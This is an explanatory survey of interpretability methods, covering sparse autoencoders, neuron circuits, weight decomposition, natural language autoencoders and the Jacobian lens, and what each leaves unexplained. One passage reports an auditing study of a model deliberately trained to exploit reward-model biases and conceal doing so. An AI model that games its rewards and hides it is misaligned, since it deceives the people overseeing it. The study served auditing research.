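They also tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they counted how often its name appears in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently named elements almost always had a feature, and rarely named ones did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept was as likely as not to have a feature was similar in all four categories.

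In each dictionary, this threshold was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, which are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in that sample, which left about 12 million live features. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

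Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may come from Zipf's law, the 1/rank pattern of the illustration. If the concept with rank r has a frequency of c/r, a dictionary of N features covers concepts down to a frequency of c/N. This matches their result if c is slightly below 1. The count of dead features is less certain for the largest dictionary, because a feature is called dead if it doesn't activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of being absent from such a sample, so some "dead" features may just be very rare.

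The experiment also can't separate the effect of a concept being rare in the SAEs' training data from the effect of it being rare in Sonnet's. The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAEs was also rare for Sonnet. Sonnet may represent such concepts more weakly, which would make them harder for an SAE to find even if it had seen many examples.

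### Olah's dark matter argument

In Anthropic's July 2024 research update, Olah argued that dictionaries of this size capture only a small part of a model's features. The largest one had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about where streets cross. Olah assumed at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks per neighborhood, which suggests at least 100 times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Similarly, Claude knew who Olah was, but the dictionary was far from having a feature for him. Models may also have features for memorized passages, which could be numerous and extremely rare.

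He concluded that such features could be the vast majority, although they matter less because they rarely occur. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that at first shows only the brightest stars and reveals fainter ones as it improves. He thought that features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without a significant breakthrough. He left open whether someone could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient.

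The compute needed for training supports his doubt. Templeton and colleagues note that this compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times, then learning concepts 100 times rarer with a dictionary 100 times larger also takes 100 times as much data, and so about 10,000 times as much compute.

The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that a model has a separate feature for everything it knows. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can specify a concept by combining others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Claude might represent a coffee shop through its street, its type of business and the words in its name, all of which could already have features. The shop would then have no feature of its own in the dictionary, but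 the reconstruction would still contain the information about it.

Even a concept with its own direction may not stay entirely in the error. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out what an ideal dictionary can leave out once training has reached a minimum of the loss. The loss in this analysis has a penalty of 2λ per unit of feature strength. If a missing concept has strength s and lies at an angle θ to an existing feature, turning that feature on slightly lowers the loss whenever

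s · cos θ > λ

Existing features therefore pick up part of any strong missing concept that points in nearly the same direction.

A rare subtype of a common concept tends to blur into the broader concept's feature. If "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, a dictionary with a "dog" feature but no "labrador" feature isn't stable. The "dog" feature shifts to absorb some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles. But a concept that varies widely while each existing feature is off can remain in the error, so a rare concept that is independent of the dictionary's categories is more likely to stay there. This analysis assumes a perfect encoder, which real SAEs don't have.

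### Can better training reach rarer concepts?

SAEs can miss rare concepts even when they have enough features to represent them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. The most common direction appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, enough for one per direction.

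All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. The most common 8% of directions accounted for only about 55% of occurrences, so features that matched no single true direction probably accounted for much of the rest of the variance that the three weaker SAEs explained.

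Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, explain one reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave out rare concepts first. Training can correct a feature's direction only on inputs where the concept is present. For an isolated feature, the average correction is therefore proportional to the concept's frequency, so a concept 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to learn. With 16,384 concepts and frequencies proportional to 1/rank, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long on the slowest direction as on the fastest. Most SAEs use the optimizer Adam, which rescales each step, but the gap is still at least 128-fold in a simplified setting.

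The BeFOND paper proves that a different rescaling, based on the Fisher information, gives rare and common concepts the same learning rate. The proof holds the feature strengths fixed during learning and assumes that they match the model's prior expectations on average. BeFOND uses this rescaling and replaces the encoder's single pass with a repeated search, in which overlapping features compete to explain the activation.

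On artificial data with 16,384 concepts and as many features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of concepts better than any other method tested. The researchers also trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 features on Gemma 2 2B and tested how well a classifier could recognize concepts from a single feature. BeFOND's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9% over this range, while two standard types of SAE gained only about 0.6 percentage points. At the largest size, BeFOND matched a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion tokens after training on about 6 million.

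This is the kind of reduction in data that Olah hoped for, although each BeFOND step needs more compute. It is less clear whether BeFOND solves his problem, because the classification tasks covered concepts that people had already labeled and so don't measure how many rare concepts it found in Gemma.

A larger dictionary may also use its additional features on concepts that a smaller one already covers. One San Francisco feature in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had some features for entirely new concepts, including a group of earthquake features.

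Michaud and colleagues show that this could become a serious problem if some concepts have several dimensions. Covering a common circle or other shape more finely may lower the loss more than learning a rare concept would. They suppose that n features reduce the error on each concept to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, which measures how quickly concept frequencies fall, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows only as

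N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common shape took up most of the dictionary, and 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

It is still unknown whether real SAEs behave this way. SAEs stopped adding features early when points on the artificial shapes also varied in their distance from the center. If real models have shapes like these, SAEs would need few features to cover them.

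### Concepts spread over many dimensions

An SAE can also lose a strong concept even if its dictionary has every direction it needs. The sparsity penalty makes the SAE drop weak contributions, and a strong concept spread over hundreds of directions can have only a small part along each one.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a version of this. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as

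h = a · v₁ + b · g

The first term represents a cue, such as the word "wait", and always lies along the same direction v₁. The vector g varies randomly and evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. It represents the many ways a model can phrase or order the same reasoning.

The dictionary has a feature for each of the k directions, all at right angles, so its contents can't be the reason for any loss. The sparse code z minimizes

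‖h − Wz‖² + λ · Σ |z_i|

where W holds the feature directions. Each entry of the best code is the activation's component along that direction, moved toward zero by λ/2. Components smaller than λ/2 disappear.

The code therefore keeps the cue at a strength of a − λ/2, as long as this is positive. The other components have a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as the number of directions grows, while the threshold stays the same. Ma and colleagues show that the average squared length of what the code keeps from these directions is at most

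b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Here u is the threshold divided by the typical size of a component.

Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that the cue and the spread component are equally strong. The code keeps the cue at 80% of its strength, which is 64% of its squared length. For the spread component, it keeps about 33% of the squared length with 10 directions, 1.2% with 100 and less than 0.001% with 400. (These are exact averages, which are below the bound.)

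The same happens in an SAE that keeps only the K largest entries. The share it keeps of the spread component's squared length is on average at most

K / (k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

With 50 active features and 3,000 directions, that is 32%. The actual average is about 13%. A cue as strong as the whole spread component would almost certainly survive.

Adding features with new directions doesn't help in this setting, because no direction is missing. Reducing the penalty or letting more features be active at once would help. The nonlinear error in the middle layers of Gemma 2 followed the same pattern, and widely spread concepts are one possible explanation.

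Real reasoning is probably less random than g. If certain phrasings or steps recur, an SAE could learn a feature for each common combination, which the theorem's fixed dictionary can't do. Ma and colleagues describe the analysis as motivation for their experiments, not a full account of how SAEs learn.

### Testing supposed reasoning features

Several earlier studies identified "reasoning features" by comparing each feature's activity on worked reasoning and on other text. Ma and colleagues suspected that many of these features respond to cues in the wording. They used 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The models included Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and a version of Llama trained for reasoning. For each combination, they selected the 100 features with the largest standardized difference in activity between reasoning text and ordinary web text.

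They then inserted a few of the words and phrases that most activated each feature into the ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this noticeably activated 45 to 90% of the features, even though the insertions added no reasoning. The 45% figure comes from layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and includes many weak effects, as only 23 of the 100 features there reacted strongly.

Ma and colleagues ran another test on the features that didn't react. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be detecting, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. The researchers tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Amplifying three features in Gemma 3 12B never improved the model's scores on difficult mathematics and science questions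 and often lowered them.

This is strong evidence against the usual interpretation of these features, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The method selects single features that are much more active on reasoning text, so it favors recurring cues. It would probably miss a reasoning process spread over many features, even if the dictionary captured that process well. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be distributed across features or represented nonlinearly. They also didn't check whether the SAE's error contained the missing information.

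### Larger errors on unfamiliar inputs

Both biases depend on the SAE's training text, so a dictionary should do worse on text unlike its training text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that unfamiliar inputs need more features and often leave larger errors. They first trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos, so the researchers could add typos to make the text gradually less familiar.

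At layer 6, the SAE used nearly 30% more features when every word had a typo. The model processed text one character at a time, so the typos couldn't change how it split words into tokens. Suresh and colleagues also tested a 65,536-feature SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using exam questions designed to be absent from training data. With typos in 75% of the words, the SAE used about 10% more features, and the model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%.

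They combined the error and the features into what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² / s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median error on the SAE's training data, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature is active in training. The score rises when the error is large or when rare features are active. The table gives average scores for several kinds of text.

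| Model | Text | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | Simple stories | 527.9 |
| Small GPT-2 | Same stories, typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Small GPT-2 | Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Small GPT-2 | Shakespeare | 600.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple stories | 771.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same stories, typos in 80% of words | 858.9 |

The scores rise by 6 to 14%, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from the error. Suresh and colleagues do report larger errors for Shakespeare and poetry. They regard most of the additional features as spurious, although some may correctly describe the unusual spelling or style. In Llama, typos also split words into more tokens, which alone could activate more features.

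These SAEs had no fixed limit on the number of active features, so they could activate more of them on unfamiliar text. An SAE that always activates 50 or 100 features can't do this, so more of the unfamiliar content would probably end up in its error.

Dorrell provides related evidence about what a dictionary misses on unfamiliar text. Dorrell tested whether pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small, trained on English web pages, met the conditions for an ideal dictionary. Among 3,700 features, no pair violated these conditions on the training text or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature that responds to French loan words in English was active across much of French Wikipedia, including whenever a feature for words like "as" was active.

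In a separate check of the reconstruction error, the clearest problems were in code. Some features that respond to web page formatting also responded to white space in code, and the error still contained structure that the dictionary could usefully have captured. This is one reason to train dictionaries on text from a single field.

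## Other decompositions and what they leave over

### Dictionaries for a single field

A dictionary trained on text from one field has room for concepts that a general dictionary would leave out as too rare. The medical SAEs for Gemma 2 left less variance unexplained than Gemma Scope SAEs did. O'Neill and colleagues found that replacing the model's activations with the medical SAEs' reconstructions worsened its predictions less than using Gemma Scope's reconstructions.

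The features were also more specialized. O'Neill and colleagues list features for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear and a test that uses an enzyme to tell bacteria apart. Their list for a Gemma Scope SAE covers medical images, but most of the listed features respond to common words such as "often", "get" and "used".

The main results don't cover text from other fields, so it is unclear how much breadth the medical SAEs lose. The SAEs may also be narrower than "medical" suggests, because one collection of entrance exam questions supplies about 183,000 of the 195,000 training examples, or 94%, and only 450 come from a set of questions about biomedical research. Every example also has the same layout, which the researchers chose so that the SAEs wouldn't need many features for the structure of the text, so some of the gain may come from the uniform format rather than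 the subject.

Having to choose the field in advance also makes it harder to learn from a model. If the model has connected two fields in a way nobody expects, a dictionary for either one may lack a feature for the connection.

### Circuits made of neurons

A decomposition into the model's own neurons has no reconstruction error, because there is nothing to reconstruct. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can be about as small as circuits made of SAE features. This is evidence against the usual objection that neurons respond to too many unrelated things, so a circuit would need far more neurons than SAE features.

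Part of the improvement over earlier work comes from measuring neurons' activations before the MLP multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the numbers after this multiplication, each of which mixes thousands of neurons. Using the activations from before the multiplication made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The rest comes from a better estimate of each neuron's effect. The formula is similar to the one for sparse feature circuits, but Arora and colleagues take the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that holds attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed. They use the copy only to choose the neurons, and they test the resulting circuit in the original model.

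On subject-verb agreement, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The SAE circuits in the comparison were allowed to include SAE errors as nodes, which the neuron circuits don't need.

A list of 200 neurons doesn't explain how the neurons affect each other. To trace these effects, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most influential neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain why one token attends to another.

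A case study shows the difficulty of describing the neurons most clearly. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Tracing found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. The researchers had excluded 12 others by hand. Each neuron already had a description written by a language model, the best of 20 candidates. From the 257, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

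Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that the descriptions of these neurons are roughly right, but the explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, 91% of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that both the grouping and the descriptions need to improve.

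### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. Its parts always combine into a network with the original architecture, whereas a transcoder can learn steps that the original could not perform. Attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the approach in 2025, mostly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to extend it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

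VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how far the input points along v_c and adds that amount of u_c to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents miss, so adding it to them gives the matrix exactly, by definition. An error node also makes a sum exact in this way, but training pushes Δ to be small and unnecessary.

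A separate network predicts how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training keeps these numbers low, so that few subcomponents count as important at once. It then replaces W with

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

where each m_c can take any value from g_c to 1, and m_Δ any value from 0 to 1. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice. There are far too many choices to test, so the earlier stochastic method tried random ones. VPD also searches for the ones that do the most damage.

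This is much stricter than switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose two subcomponents change an output by +5 and −5. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one shifts the output by 5, so both must count as important.

The rule also prevents memorization. A decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for every training example, each producing the right output for that example alone. It would look perfect if only one were active at a time, but under VPD's rule the others may be active too, and they would make the output wrong. Olah's toy transcoder, which learned a feature for one common input, was not subject to such a rule.

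VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were important for an average token. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with capacities from half to four times the original, and the number of subcomponents in use hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all their extra features, often by splitting existing ones. This suggests that the number of parts VPD finds depends on the model rather than on the capacity chosen for the decomposition.

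The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to train a model to the same loss. All rows except the first leave out Δ.

| Parts of the model in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
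| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Leaving out Δ alone does little harm. But a readable account of one token would use only the roughly 205 important subcomponents, which raises the loss by 0.23 nats and lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 21%. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, whereas VPD decomposes every layer. The comparison favors VPD, though the two models are very different in size. The remainder now consists mostly of thousands of subcomponents that are classified as unimportant but matter in combination.

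Searching longer for damaging combinations makes this more obvious. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320. The researchers think a much more robust decomposition is possible, though they don't want complete robustness, because a determined search can exploit interference between parts that have no real role. They are unsure whether this decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single prompts to be combined into an account of the whole model.

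VPD explains attention better than most methods do. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents spanning several attention heads makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the two sharply reduced this attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. Attribution graphs built with CLTs can't show this, because they hold attention patterns fixed.

The interactions between subcomponents are less well understood. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs that show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but these graphs aren't enough to compute the model's output. That would require the exact function connecting the subcomponents, including what happens at each MLP neuron, and work on this is preliminary.

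The researchers also tested their understanding by editing the model. Several subcomponents respond to the first character of an emoticon, and the researchers changed the output direction of one so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with less change elsewhere. They had chosen the task because it looked easy for their method.

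### Training models to be sparse

Researchers can also train a model that is easier to take apart, instead of decomposing a finished one. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For several simple tasks, the researchers removed the parts of the model that the task didn't require, leaving small circuits that need no dictionary and have no reconstruction error. Many of the remaining neurons corresponded to recognizable concepts, with few connections between them.

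At a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Models whose knowledge anyone would want to extract are far larger. The researchers also report early results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones, but this again raises the question of whether the substitute works the same way as the original.

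### Translating activations into text

The methods so far produce parts that someone still has to name. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average of

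‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

Starting from plain copies of the model led to nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. The NLAs explained 30 to 40% of the variance after this stage and 60 to 80% after reinforcement learning. The final range is equivalent to an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4, about the same as for many SAEs, although the NLA figures are for activations rescaled to the same length.

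Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful description. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than the NLAs for two smaller models but did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

To check whether the two parts had developed a code that people can't read, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

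The descriptions nevertheless contain many false claims, and further training didn't noticeably reduce the rate. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims on the right subject helped more than unrelated ones, so a description can help the reconstructor even when its details are wrong.

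People can check an NLA's claims about the input by reading the input. The claims that would make an NLA useful are about what the model is thinking, and these are much harder to check. One way is to edit a description and see whether the model's output changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to rhymes with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

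The strongest evidence that NLAs can recover knowledge that a dictionary misses comes from an auditing experiment. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE for this model on general text, without the invented documents. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions identified that idea and sometimes named the fictional study behind it. AI agents using the NLA could find the cause of the behavior without access to the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help agents do this.

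The verbalizer may have read the idea from the activation, or it may have recognized a familiar pattern and supplied the explanation from its own weights, since it began as a copy of a model trained on the documents. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the model has learned, provided the claim is true. But in the second case the description would not be evidence of what the model was representing at that moment. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea.

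NLAs can't show how a model arranges or combines its concepts, or what algorithm it uses. They may also miss information that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't report. NLAs also write hundreds of tokens for each activation, which becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

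The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a much cheaper way to turn an activation into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces it and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final activations, and average the result over many contexts:

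J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here t is the token where the change occurs, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

In the J-lens, each word corresponds to a direction, and an activation in the middle layers typically contains about 25 of these directions at a noticeable strength. Together they never account for more than 10% of the activation's variance, so by the standards of an SAE, the J-lens misses nearly all of the activation.

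The J-lens can describe only a small part of the vector that represents each concept, with about 6 or 7% of the variance, but editing that part affects the model's answers much more than editing the rest. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they tried to replace its choice with another from the same category by editing its activations. Edits along the part that the J-lens can describe put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Edits of the same size along the rest of the vector did so in only 5%.

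Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions had similarly selective effects. Accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed the directions over a wide range of layers. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, grammar judgments and sentiment classification barely changed. A decomposition can therefore leave out more than 90% of the variance and still include much of what the model uses for certain kinds of reasoning.

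The other 90% still matters, because the model uses it for fluent text and routine processing. SAE features that don't align with the J-lens mostly concern grammar and similar routine functions. But the SAE dictionary is also incomplete, so this evidence can't reveal content that both methods miss.

The J-lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and a concept with no name may not appear at all. Its output is a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and in the first third of the layers nearly all of them are noise. Either those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they do and the lens fails to detect it.

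Two refinements address some of this noise, though both still produce lists of words. The R-lens changes how the effects are traced backward through the model. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, adopts that change and also sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. Anthropic says it identifies the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but gives no figures and describes the work as preliminary.

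### The gap between a part and its description

Each of these methods can reduce or avoid reconstruction error without telling people what the parts mean. The difference between what a part does and how its label describes it is a second gap, which could be called description error. One way to measure it is to have a language model predict, from the label alone, which passages activate a feature. The F1 score for these predictions combines recall, the share of activating passages the model identifies, with precision, the share of its predicted passages that do activate the feature. A perfect score is 1.

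The example features score between 0.91 and 1.00 in the medical study and between 0.91 and 0.99 for Gemma Scope. These scores measure how accurate a label is, and a feature with an accurate label may still not be worth knowing about. One of the best Gemma Scope labels, for example, is for the word "get". O'Neill and colleagues selected these examples, so the average feature probably has a less accurate label.

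Such scores can also overstate how well a label would work in practice. Suppose a test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, and the label leads to the right prediction for 95% of each. The F1 score is 0.95. But if the feature is active in only one passage in 1,000, then among 100,000 passages the label would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the feature and wrongly pick out 4,995 that don't. Only about 2% of its positive predictions would be right. The error rate on ordinary passages may be much lower than 5%, but a balanced test with a few dozen passages couldn't show that. The problem is worst for rare features, which are the ones that larger or more specialized dictionaries add.

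Some errors come from labels that describe the wrong kind of pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues found two subcomponents that respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text, but the automatic labels did not reflect this. The first labels for addition features in attribution graphs also described the wrong pattern.

Reducing reconstruction error doesn't have to increase description error, or vice versa. The medical SAEs had less reconstruction error than Gemma Scope, and their labels scored higher on average, although the dictionaries differed in size. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model pick out the one passage that didn't belong with others that activate the same part. VPD's subcomponents did about as well on this test as ordinary transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored those with an importance below 0.1, and VPD reproduced the model's output better for a given number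 of active parts.

The neuron circuits are the clearest case in which the difficulty does move. They have no reconstruction error, so everything unexplained is in the neurons' descriptions and connections. In the Dallas example, the researchers' account covered 23 of the 257 neurons. An SAE circuit for the same prompt might have had fewer parts to describe, but some of the computation would have been in its error nodes.

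NLAs come closest to measuring both gaps at once, because the reconstructor's only input is the description. Their FVU of 0.2 to 0.4 includes what the description leaves out and what the reconstructor fails to recover from it. It doesn't fully capture false claims in the description, since some of these help the reconstruction. An equivalent test for an SAE would be to predict the strength of every feature from its label and the input text, then rebuild the activation from those predictions. The resulting FVU would almost certainly be higher than the SAE's usual FVU, which uses the true feature strengths and doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct.

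## Whether a model's most novel knowledge lies in the remainder

People who study a model to learn from it care most about the knowledge that is new to them. How much of that knowledge lies in the unexplained remainder depends on what "new" means.

### Rare, unknown and worked out

Knowledge can be rare in the training data. The melting point of an obscure compound may appear in a single paper, although the chemist who measured it knows it well. Researchers usually measure this rarity by counting names, tokens or documents. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such counts as necessary but not sufficient. Some knowledge is rare because it combines common things in an unusual way, and some because it is a practical skill that people seldom write down.

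Knowledge can also be unknown to people, however often it appears. A pattern in DNA may occur in millions of sequences without any biologist having noticed it.

Finally, a model can derive an answer while it runs. If a question takes several steps to answer, the answer may appear nowhere in the training data, even if the model has learned every fact needed to derive it.

Rare concepts are more likely to end up in the remainder, because an SAE gains little from a feature it rarely uses. Whether people already know a concept has no direct effect, because an SAE trains without labels. It matters later, when someone has to recognize what a feature stands for. Whether a result that the model works out ends up in the remainder depends largely on how the model represents it. A model that works out that Dallas is in Texas can use the same direction for Texas that it uses everywhere else, and a dictionary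 probably has a feature for that direction. An intermediate idea that the model forms for one problem may have no such feature.

### Reasons to expect it in the remainder

One reason to expect a model's most novel knowledge to be concentrated in the remainder is that SAEs tend to miss rare concepts, and not only in language models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features in SAEs for image models to attributes that people had labeled in photographs of birds. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed it. The paper attributes this to the SAE having too few examples to learn a feature. It also gives a reason to distrust apparent matches for rare concepts. Even an untrained SAE scored steadily better as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, because more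 features give more chances of a match.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) shows the same bias in reconstruction errors. In three layers of GPT-2 small, the SAE's squared error on single tokens was larger for those less common in web text. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens, probably because a rare pair often consists of two common tokens. An SAE may therefore lose less information about a rare combination of familiar parts than about a rare thing that has its own direction.

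SAE training data also contains little text that resembles a model's most advanced work. Most dictionaries are trained on ordinary web text, which includes few unsolved research problems. A concept that the model uses heavily on such problems may therefore be very rare in the training data. Results the model works out may also be spread over many dimensions or several layers, making them harder to capture with an SAE trained on one layer.

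*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) suggests that a model's strongest play may depend on representations unfamiliar to humans. The study examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encode human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy falls to between 50 and 65%. But these unfamiliar representations aren't necessarily in the remainder, because a concept humans don't recognize can still occur often and have a single direction.

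### Reasons to expect it in the dictionary

The best argument against concentration is that regularities unknown to people are often common in the data. A feature for a regularity that appears in one DNA sequence in a thousand lowers the SAE's training loss a million times as much as a feature for an equally strong one that appears in one in a billion, whether or not anybody has a name for it. Fields where people understand little of the data they collect should therefore have many unknown regularities that are common enough for the SAE to learn. Genomics is an obvious candidate. Chess is another, because a self-taught program may repeatedly use an idea that human players never developed.

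*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) goes further and argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. If people already know a concept, they can collect labeled examples and train a classifier for it. They can't do this for a concept they haven't thought of, but an SAE may still include it among its features.

The remainder is also partly accessible without the dictionary. Much of the reconstruction error is linear in the activation, and a linear probe, here a classifier that computes w · x + b from the raw activation x, can detect a direction that the dictionary lacks. A chemist who wants to know whether a model represents a rare class of compounds could label a few hundred examples and train a probe, even if no SAE has a feature for the class.

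A dictionary may also fail to find a concept because the model does not represent it clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2024 study of chess models in which linear probes scored below 0.95 F1 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts. The dictionaries did worst on those same concepts, so there may have been little for them to find.

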